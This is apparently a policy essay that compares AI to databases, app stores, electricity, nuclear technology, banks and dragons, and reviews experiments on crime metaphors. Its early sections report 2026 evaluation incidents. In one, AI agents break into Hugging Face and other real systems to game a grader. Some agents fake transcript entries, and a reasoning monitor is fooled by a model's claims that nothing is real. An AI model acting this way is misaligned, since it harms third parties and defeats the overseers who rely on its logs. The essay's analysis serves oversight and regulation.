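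The agents divided up the work, with one sending hundreds of assignments to others, which passed parts of them on. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the rest useful information. They also got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally exposed online, and from 11 July about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained a limited amount of private data.

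METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. They had worked out the flags within hours of setting up the message board, but inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that a grader would reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They looked for clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without the attack by submitting the flags on the first day.

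Some agents objected. One paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Others described the attack as unethical and left. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

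### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems, which agents had also been attacking. Investigators then found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these passwords after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and told the public on 21 July.

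Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, a team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced another alarm to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, agents overloaded the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased an earlier message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

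Someone who thought of AI as a database would ask who was using the system and why. OpenAI's research staff were using it to find out how dangerous a model was, which few governments would want to discourage, and nothing about that use would have prompted an inspection. The comparison does fit Hugging Face's side of the incident because, like any company that stores private data, it had passwords to protect and a breach to announce.

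A regulator auditing a database can also normally rely on its log, because the software has no reason to falsify it. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied had expressed interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had successfully faked. These fakes were small trials aimed at deceiving the grader, not people. Still, a regulator who planned to investigate an agent from the agent's records would need to store them where the agent couldn't reach them.

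An app store's reviewers would have seen little of this, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Those agents did their harm before any product was sold. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made generally available on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A reviewer would have examined that model, but with the safeguards that OpenAI removed for the test still in place.

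Other products can also cause harm before they are sold. Drug trials can injure people years before pharmacies stock the drug, and governments regulate the trials for that reason. So the fact that AI can cause harm before sale doesn't by itself show that it needs a new kind of regulation.

### Four break-ins at Anthropic and one at a government tester

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six of those runs, four of which involved the same organisation. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

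In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

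| Model | Internet access | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Open by mistake | Broke into other parties' systems after failing to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | Took data from a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then used a security company's credentials |
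| Internal research model | Open by mistake | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5, tested by the UK institute | Given deliberately | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet |

The claim that no user asked for the harmful act is weaker here than in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's instructions ruled out any method except exploiting the specified weakness. Anthropic told Claude to break into a system and get the flag, and set no limits on where to look. Anthropic shares the blame because it assigned the attack, even though Claude attacked the wrong target.

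Anthropic at first took much the same view and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It withdrew that judgement in September, after restarting Mythos 5 from various points in its record and changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly went ahead with the attack anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that it had been reckless.

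The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission. The internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, which Anthropic initially found encouraging. But when Anthropic reran that episode, the model usually carried on.

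A misconfigured database can also do serious damage, and companies regularly leave customer records open to anyone who looks. But the records stay where they are until somebody takes them. In Anthropic's tests, a similar mistake allowed the software itself to find somebody else's records. A regulator used to databases would ask what an outsider could reach through the gap, but might not think to ask what the system could reach.

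The UK institute's case is a bigger problem for the app-store comparison. The institute was doing roughly what an app store's reviewers do, checking another organisation's product for danger, when the unauthorised actions took place. Apple's reviewers can open a sleep-tracking app with little risk to third parties. Reviewers of AI agents need secure facilities, so a law that created more reviewers without paying for those facilities could lead to more incidents.

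### Open connections and missing safeguards

Defenders of the comparisons can reply that none of this involved a product as customers buy it. Developers had switched off the safeguards in all of these tests, and in four of the cases the break-in depended on a connection somebody had left open by mistake. On this view, the lesson is that AI companies should run their laboratories more carefully, which has little to do with a bank that puts a chatbot on its website.

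The developers' own experiments support much of this. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would try to compromise the systems around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. OpenAI also says its monitoring, had it been switched on, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that one of its released safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents and that another would have blocked two of them.

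The companies produced these results themselves, after they knew what to look for. In one discouraging result, a type of monitor that Anthropic tried, which checks a model's reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, and those statements misled the monitor as well.

Developers deliberately switch off safeguards to learn what a model can do without them, and they will have to keep doing so with each new model. Every frontier model therefore runs for some time without safeguards, the condition that led to these attacks, before anyone knows its full abilities. A regulator who sees only the finished product will miss this stage. Open-weight models are a further difficulty, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's controls, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable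 abilities soon.

The reply limits what the incidents prove about ordinary products. The comparison with databases still fails, because Oracle never needed a safeguard to stop an idle copy of its software from attacking another company.

### Worms and unreliable workers

Software that spreads without further instruction is much older than today's AI agents. In 1988 a graduate student released a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It spread far faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. Nobody sold it or chose which machines it entered. Worms have existed for decades, so acting without further instruction is not enough on its own to make AI unlike a database.

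A worm carries out a routine that its author wrote, so defenders who have a copy can read it, learn which weakness it uses and fix that weakness. OpenAI's agents, which had no such routine, found weaknesses that nobody had known about, gave up approaches that failed and invented rules for sharing the work. On Thursday 9 July, most of the agents were trying to deceive the grader. Defenders who had studied them that day would have had little reason to expect an attack on another company that Saturday. The worm is still a useful precedent on responsibility, since its author answered for the damage even though he hadn't chosen the victims.

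Another objection is that agents are too unreliable for their independence to matter much. There is plenty of evidence that they are unreliable, some of it from the same incident. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts because there were too many for people to read. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one early draft and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. The agents in the attack crashed their own machines, ignored one another's requests to wait and never found a general way to fool the grader.

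That is a strong objection to forecasts that agents will soon replace most office workers, but a poor argument for treating them as harmless, because failure helped cause the damage. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI reports that some agents tried riskier strategies as they put more effort into tasks they couldn't solve. A database that can't answer a query returns an error message or an empty table, whereas an agent that can't do its job may look for some other way to satisfy whoever grades its work.

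### What incidents can show about frequency

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts establish that agents can break into a stranger's systems when nobody has chosen that target. METR reached its own findings about the Hugging Face attack from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, though it did not set out to check OpenAI's report. It is much harder to say how often such break-ins happen. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, concludes that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is real.

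The rates depend heavily on the denominator. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search is about one in 23,500. But in most of those runs, Claude may never have had both an open connection and a reason to use it. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 attack, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These were simulations, so the models' statements that nothing was real were correct, and the models might have behaved better with real targets. The 700 OpenAI agents that attacked were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands the company launched, but they included nearly all the agents that were already on the message board when the attack began.

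A regulator could use the overall rate to help estimate how many incidents to expect from a year of testing. The rate under bad conditions is more useful for deciding how secure a test environment has to be, because a developer running tens of thousands of agents at once will sooner or later create those conditions by accident.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them, and a developer that has reported no break-ins may not have searched. Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's announcement, and the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. It has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and reports no other case as serious, though it used Claude to examine the 9.2 million flagged by an initial filter. METR couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, had misled it about the other agents'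 conduct.

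## Electricity, nuclear technology, banks and dragons: what other comparisons recommend

The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, which regulators have little reason to inspect if they treat AI like a database or an app store. Critics of these two comparisons often propose another. Some compare AI to a technology with a longer or more dangerous history, such as electricity or nuclear power. Others compare AI companies to banks, or describe AI as a new kind of actor in society.

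### Fifty-five comparisons in five groups

*AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 comparisons for AI. It groups them by the aspect of AI that each describes and notes what each brings to policymakers' attention. The table takes one comparison from each group and restates the concern it raises as a policy.

| Group | Example | Policy it suggests |
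|---|---|---|
| Essence: what AI is | A black box | Make companies explain automated decisions and name someone accountable |
| Operation: how it works | A technology base that others build on | Hold the developer liable for faults that spread into other firms' products |
| Relation: how people stand towards it | An animal | Decide who answers for the harm it does, as the law does for dogs |
| Function: what people use it for | A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Limit its spread to other countries |
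| Impact: its side effects | A pollutant of society | Protect the reliability of online information |

The same comparison can also have opposing effects. Calling AI a black box draws attention to how little anyone can explain about its output, but Maas notes that the term can hide the human decisions behind a system and make the system seem impossible to change.

Maas's 55 comparisons do not include databases, app stores or banks. Most of the 55 describe the technology, whereas app stores and banks are comparisons for the companies that own it. This difference affects the rules people propose, because a rule for a technology applies to whoever makes or uses it, while a rule for a company can cover everything the company does, including work on models it never sells.

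Maas also writes that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is too generous once somebody draws a prediction from it, because the prediction can be false. Thomas Reid compared the other planets to the Earth to argue that they might be inhabited. The comparison suited his purpose, but Jupiter turned out to have no inhabitants.

### Electricity and the slow spread of AI

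Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that after a new method such as the language model is invented, somebody has to make a product from it, and companies have to adopt the product and then change how they work. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics.

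Narayanan and Kapoor found early signs of the same delay in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has surely grown since, but trying a tool is a much smaller change than reorganising a business around it.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases doctors had already identified.

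If AI spreads over decades, societies have time to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use that time to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. A criminal's request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model as a marketer's, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in spam filters, secure browsers and staff training. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful models and bans on open-weight ones. They argue that a single leak or flaw does more damage if only a few companies have the technology.

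This leads to much the same policy as the database comparison, which is to regulate uses rather than models, but for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society profoundly and think governments can best shape that change where people use AI. But they also support some measures aimed at developers, such as transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

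Many readers took "normal" to mean there was nothing to worry about. In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. The delusions some people develop while talking to chatbots had surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had forecast had not happened. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. In 2026, an interviewer for Persuasion told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity felt "pretty abnormal" to him, and Narayanan replied that people should certainly take it seriously.

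The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market but not of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argues that AI isn't a normal technology because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't foresee. He thinks this could justify extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The slow spread of electricity is therefore no reason to worry less about misuse. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

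They think it can, and cite fuzzers, programs that search software for flaws far faster than an unaided person. Fuzzers have been free to everyone for years, and defenders have used them to make software safer. The precedent is encouraging, but a fuzzer only reports the flaws it finds, whereas OpenAI's agents used the flaws they found to break into another company.

Other critics expect the delays to disappear. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself, until it can overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those limits are outside the system. For example, an AI can't shorten a drug trial by redesigning itself. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns how quickly a company develops AI, not how quickly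 everyone else puts it to use.

The Hugging Face attack is a more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that AI's benefits and risks arise from deployment, not development. They also expected a system without common sense to fail in less critical settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents did fail in a less critical setting, but that failure itself caused the damage. However, Hugging Face noticed the intruders and shut them out, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

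Their criteria allow a rule about testing. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it anticipates harm that has not happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A law requiring AI companies to secure their tests would respond to break-ins that have already happened and would apply to the companies that ran the tests. If a legislature passed it in the usual way, it would be a fairly ordinary law.

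### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) sorts them into four groups: the early years of the bomb, strategy between rival states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. The works compare the two technologies on the scale of possible harm, the mix of civil and military uses, and competition between great powers. The best-known proposal is an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Other proposals would control advanced chips much as governments control uranium.

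Critics reply that AI and nuclear technology are too different. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, but they don't emit radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Open-weight models also have no nuclear counterpart. Kapoor and Narayanan add that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because every weapon needed enriched uranium, whereas rivals can match a frontier AI model within months.

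Hatz accepts most of these differences. Her main finding is that the comparison has three uses that don't require close similarity. It supplies concepts. For example, some strategists adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from seizing a decisive lead because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. It also supplies warnings. Because Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security, one author rejects plans that delay AI safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve a lead.

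The third use is to widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Hesse valued analogies in science for a similar reason. Between 1944 and 1951, for example, senior officials seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States proposed one version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Even if chips are unlike uranium, this history shows that governments once considered giving up that much control, and that a rival will probably refuse a deal that locks in its disadvantage.

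The finding is logically persuasive, but the evidence is limited. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so people who found the comparison useless were unlikely to appear among the 43. She also studied how scholars use the comparison, not whether officials who hear it consider more options. The comparison might even narrow their thinking, since an official worried about a bomb may not spend much time on hiring software.

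It also matters which nuclear technology AI is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor think weapons are the wrong comparison for accidents and prefer nuclear power. They argue that governments raced to build bombs but not power stations because an accident at a power station harms the people living nearby, who then turn against the industry. Some works on domestic safety in Hatz's review recommend a principle from nuclear power called affirmative safety, under which the developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance.

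That principle suits unreleased AI better than anything in the history of databases, because a reactor can harm people nearby before its owner sells any electricity. But it is harder to apply to AI than to reactors. A regulator needs an agreed way to measure risk before setting a limit, and the works Hatz reviews acknowledge that safety goals for AI may be ambiguous and that its workings are opaque.

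### Banks and the examiner in the building

Another familiar comparison is with the approval of medicines, in which a company runs trials and a regulator then decides whether it may sell the drug. In May 2026 a podcast, Scaling Laws' *Rapid Response* (2026), discussed reported White House plans to vet frontier models before release under the heading of an "FDA for AI", after the American drug regulator. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) sees several problems with a simple version of this approach, including that the product is hard to define and the possible harms are deeply uncertain. Unlike a pill, which is the same in every pharmacy, a model becomes a different product when someone gives it new tools or removes its safeguards.

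Dean Ball, who complained about the cost of release delays, had already argued with Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. Ball also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules constrain later ones and may lock in a bad arrangement. A rule about companies has some advantage here because it depends less on how a model is defined, and that definition may be out of date in a year.

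Bank supervision is the most developed example of supervising a company rather than approving its products. Two professors at the Wharton business school recommend it as the model for AI, in an article that A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026) quotes and attacks. They argue that banks are too complex for legislation alone, too important to leave to the market and "too dynamic for one-time approval". Bank examiners often work inside the institutions they oversee and see information that the bank could never safely publish. The professors propose a similar supervisor for AI, paid for by AI companies, with leaders the president could remove and expert staff protected from daily politics.

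An examiner at OpenAI could have followed up on the warning signs that came weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Legal powers would also have helped METR at Anthropic, which could remove evidence that METR considered important. Neither case required anyone to decide in advance whether a particular model was safe.

A Plebe's Site objects that Silvergate, Signature and First Republic all failed under supervision. They had funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, a basic error that examiners should have caught. These failures show that supervision is unreliable, but judging whether it is useless would also require knowing how many banks it has saved. The blog's other objection, that Chinese spies could steal AI companies' secrets from the government, is harder to dismiss, because sharing secrets with the government creates more copies that could be stolen.

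The comparison with banks is weakest on measurement. Bank supervisors can check how much capital a bank has to absorb losses and how much cash it could raise quickly, but no comparable figure shows whether an AI company has its agents under control. If a bank fails, deposit insurance can repay its customers, but there is no equivalent remedy once an agent has copied private data.

Supervisors also need enforcement powers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post on LessWrong, cites a proposal to let supervisors "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" a model's deployment. Without some threat of punishment, according to the post, they could be well informed about a disaster but unable to prevent it.

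Some people would rather let the industry do much of the supervising. According to the Cato Institute, AI labs and lawmakers have rallied behind a "FINRA for AI", named after the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. An article in Lawfare proposes a version in which every frontier developer would have to obey the rules, though foreign firms could not vote on them. It acknowledges that companies might capture such a body and relies on careful design to prevent this. That would be difficult because, while FINRA oversees thousands of firms, only a handful of AI developers would be writing rules for themselves and their closest competitors.

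### Gorillas and dragons

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, reject all comparisons of AI to a product, a platform or infrastructure as an "analogy trap". They propose treating certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue this because such systems screen job applicants, decide on loans, make financial trades and influence what people know, often with little human involvement. They don't claim that AI is conscious or should have rights.

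They base their policy on constitutional law. A constitution divides power so that each branch of government can restrain the others, and they want several institutions at different levels to restrain AI in a similar way. They also complain that regulators concentrate on the period after release, when the developer has already made the most important decisions.

Their proposal is also an analogy, since it compares AI systems to states and companies, so it has to pass the same test. The law can treat a company as an actor because the company can own property, pay damages and lose a case in court. A loan-scoring system can do none of this, and the bank that installed it can replace it at any time. If the bank could blame a "fourth actor" for an unfair refusal, the applicant would be worse off. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues don't want that. They complain that existing law leaves responsibility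 unclear, but a new category of actor could easily make it less clear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a better example than loan software because nobody chose their target, but OpenAI had still started them, could stop them and had to answer for them.

Ball offered a milder version of the idea in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects AIs to become a "meta character" in history, like "the market" in newspaper reports that say it is protesting against a tariff. A market isn't a person, but economists can model its incentives. Governments regulate markets mainly through exchanges, brokers and banks, so this comparison again favors supervising companies.

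Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, compares superintelligent AI to a dragon. He was responding to "The Future is for Everyone", an essay Zuckerberg published in August 2026. Zuckerberg argued that the best way to reach a good future is to deliver superintelligence to everyone, because people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". He also wanted faster approval of data centres, fewer restrictions on training data and legal protection for distillation.

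In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Newton compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one family owns nearly all the dragons and keeps a brutal peace until it splits and both sides use them in a civil war. The family understood that dragons could hurt their owners, and nobody suggested making the realm safer by giving everyone a dragon. Newton thinks Zuckerberg has turned a question about whether anyone can control these systems into one about who gets to have them. He also says Zuckerberg's essay doesn't explain what to do about a harm that allows no second attempt, such as an engineered pandemic. He recommends much more caution before release.

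The dragon comparison assumes much of what Newton has to prove. Everyone in the series has seen what a dragon can do, but Newton and Zuckerberg disagree about how dangerous a widely shared model would be. The story is also a poor argument for leaving AI with a few companies, and Newton agrees that concentrated power over AI is terrifying. A model that finds flaws in software can also help its owner repair them, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have access. These objections don't address Newton's point about control, because a defender's agent can also exceed its instructions.

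Newton observes that Zuckerberg's proposals closely match Meta's commercial needs. He also discloses that his own fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's competitors.

### One question, six answers

Because these recommendations address different problems, it helps to compare them on whether a developer must satisfy an outside body before it uses a powerful new model internally. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Platformer, no AI company had previously said publicly that it was limiting its own use of a model. OpenAI was following its own policy, and no outside body had to agree.

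Nobody cited here answers the question in quite this form, so all six answers in the table are inferred.

| Comparison | Suggested answer | Feature that drives it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational database | No | The software does nothing until someone queries it, so rules concern the data and the use | Inferred from how people treat databases |
| App store | No, not before the developer submits a product | Review begins at submission | Inferred from Apple's process |
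| Electricity | No licence, but perhaps a duty to report incidents | Benefits and harms arrive with use, and use spreads slowly | Inferred from Narayanan and Kapoor's views on licences and transparency |
| Nuclear technology | Yes | An accident can hurt outsiders before the operator sells anything | Inferred from the safety proposals that Hatz reviews |
| Banks | Not for each model, but examiners would be present and could object | The business changes too fast for one-time approval | Inferred from the Wharton professors' argument |
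| A new actor | Yes, if the model will hold real power over others | Whoever holds power needs an outside check | Inferred from Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues |

Several answers would change if someone drew on a different part of the same history. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity to show how fast a technology spreads, not how governments made it safe. In many places an inspector has to approve a building's wiring before anyone turns on the power, and someone who drew on that fact would support requiring approval before a model's release. A bank needs a licence before it opens, so the bank comparison could also support licensing each developer once. Someone thinking of nuclear weapons might say that no private company should have the model.

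The first three answers rely on the assumption that a model does little harm to outsiders until customers have it. The break-ins of 2026 contradict that assumption. The answers drawn from nuclear power and banks don't rely on it, so on this question those two comparisons are less misleading than the software ones.

The choice between requiring approval in advance and relying on an examiner depends partly on whether an outside body could recognise a dangerous model before it is used. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack, which suggests that approval could give false comfort. A developer also produces many intermediate versions of a model, and waiting for permission to use each one would be very slow. An examiner who can halt a test seems more practical, provided that the examiner acts quickly, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days.

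The rival analogies do worse on other questions. Power companies often had local monopolies because nobody wanted to pay for a second set of wires, but that doesn't help us understand an industry where the best model changes every few weeks. Someone who compares AI to uranium will probably overestimate how long a government can keep an AI capability from others. The database is still the best of the six analogies for understanding why a bank might put a cheap model in every product it sells.

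### Using several comparisons at once

Since each comparison fails somewhere, Maas recommends that policymakers ask, before relying on one, which features it emphasises, which it hides, what other metaphors they could have chosen, and what each would mean for regulation. Asking these questions takes little effort and would expose many weak arguments.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that mixing comparisons has led to an "incoherent patchwork" of regulation, because each comparison brings its own kind. They describe a similar problem with Bitcoin and other digital assets, which American authorities have treated as property for tax purposes, as commodities under one regulator and, in some cases, as securities.

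Several classifications don't have to conflict, however. A car is property, a consumer product and a machine that people need a licence to drive, and its owner can obey all the relevant laws at once. The main danger is that each regulator leaves a problem to another. A product regulator may wait for a sale, a privacy regulator for a complaint about personal data, and a competition authority for signs of market power, while nobody monitors a company's internal tests. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are right to worry about such gaps, but a government can close one by making someone responsible for it, without first deciding what AI is.

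Adding comparisons also doesn't help if they share a mistake. Maas describes a debate about whether researchers should publish AI work that criminals could misuse. Some compared AI to open science, where people share their findings, and others to computer security, where publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders fix it. Both comparisons favour publication, but people who rely on either may underestimate how much harder it is to protect a society from a new kind of fraud than to patch a program. A legislator who gets the same answer from three comparisons should check whether all three depend on the same assumption. For example, the comparisons to databases, app stores and electricity all suggest that an unreleased model can be left to its developer, and they share the assumption behind that answer.

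## Experiments and surveys: does a comparison change what people want done?

Checking comparisons for a shared mistake is worthwhile only if comparisons affect people's decisions. Writers on AI often assume they do, and the evidence they cite usually includes a series of psychology experiments about crime in a fictional city.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 in 2004 to more than 500 in 2007. Everyone then wrote down what Addison should do.

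Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people what a city should do about a real virus or beast. For the virus, people wanted to find its source, look for a vaccine and teach residents how to avoid it. For the beast, they wanted to catch it and kill or cage it. The answers about crime followed the same pattern. Readers of the virus version put more weight on reducing poverty and improving education, while readers of the beast version put more on jailing criminals and toughening the law. The two psychologists reported that a single metaphor could produce a larger difference in opinion than already existed between Democrats and Republicans.

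The first experiment used 485 students, and four more each used between 185 and 347 people recruited online. In the second, the two versions of the report differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", and people's answers still differed. In the third, people thought of a synonym for one of those words before reading a report that contained neither, and this had no effect. In the fourth, people chose which of four issues, such as the schools or the police, to investigate, and their choices matched the metaphor they had read.

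The fifth experiment moved the metaphor from the first sentence to the last, and its effect disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a comparison between two experiments in which fewer than a hundred people read each version. Samples that small can easily miss a real effect.

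In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) then had people choose from a list of policies and again found an effect. The list included more street patrols, longer sentences, school reform, welfare and jobs, and neighbourhood watch schemes with community outreach. The researchers counted the neighbourhood watch option as enforcement, but it could also count as prevention, so the size of the effect may depend partly on how they sorted the answers.

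Participants in the 2011 experiments said the crime statistics had influenced them, and very few thought the metaphor had. The psychologists took this as a sign that metaphors work without people noticing, but if the metaphor had no effect, those participants were right about what influenced them.

### Four experiments that found no effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) pointed out in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* that nobody had read a version without a metaphor, so the beast might have made readers harsher or the virus might have made them milder. Nobody had asked readers for their views beforehand either. The "one-word" version also contained other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", that could have reinforced either image.

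"When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?" (2014) reports one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States on whether describing crime as a beast or a virus changes which policies people prefer. Some participants read a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and some texts left out the other metaphors that might reinforce the main one. The first two experiments measured people's policy preferences both before and after reading. The experiments found no effect of the beast or virus metaphor, with or without the reinforcing metaphors. People wanted more enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they had read.

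A study can miss an effect because it has too few participants, so Steen and colleagues calculated how large an effect theirs could detect. They used a standard measure called *f*:

```
f = standard deviation of the group averages
    / standard deviation of answers within a group
```

Their first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium effect (*f* = 0.25), but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one (*f* = 0.10). They needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting the small effect, and recruited enough for the fourth experiment.

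To see what these values mean, suppose the neutral group's average lies midway between the other two and the answers follow a bell curve. A small effect then puts the beast and virus groups about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. In a random pair of one beast reader and one virus reader, the beast reader would favor enforcement more strongly about 57% of the time. The figure would be 67% for a medium effect and 50% for no effect. A small effect could decide a close vote, but it would leave most of the disagreement between people unexplained.

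In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) ran three preliminary surveys and two more experiments. They found that opinion about crime had shifted since their earlier work, and that the metaphors still influenced it. Such a shift could explain why studies disagree, because if most people already prefer the same policy, few are left for a metaphor to persuade. But researchers could give that explanation after any failed replication. It would be more convincing if they predicted in advance which policies a metaphor could still affect.

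Together, the studies suggest that a briefly mentioned metaphor has a small effect at most, and perhaps only under certain conditions. Stronger claims are common, however. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) cites the 2013 experiments as evidence that metaphors can overcome fixed biases in politically divided communities, but experiments using a paragraph about Addison are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

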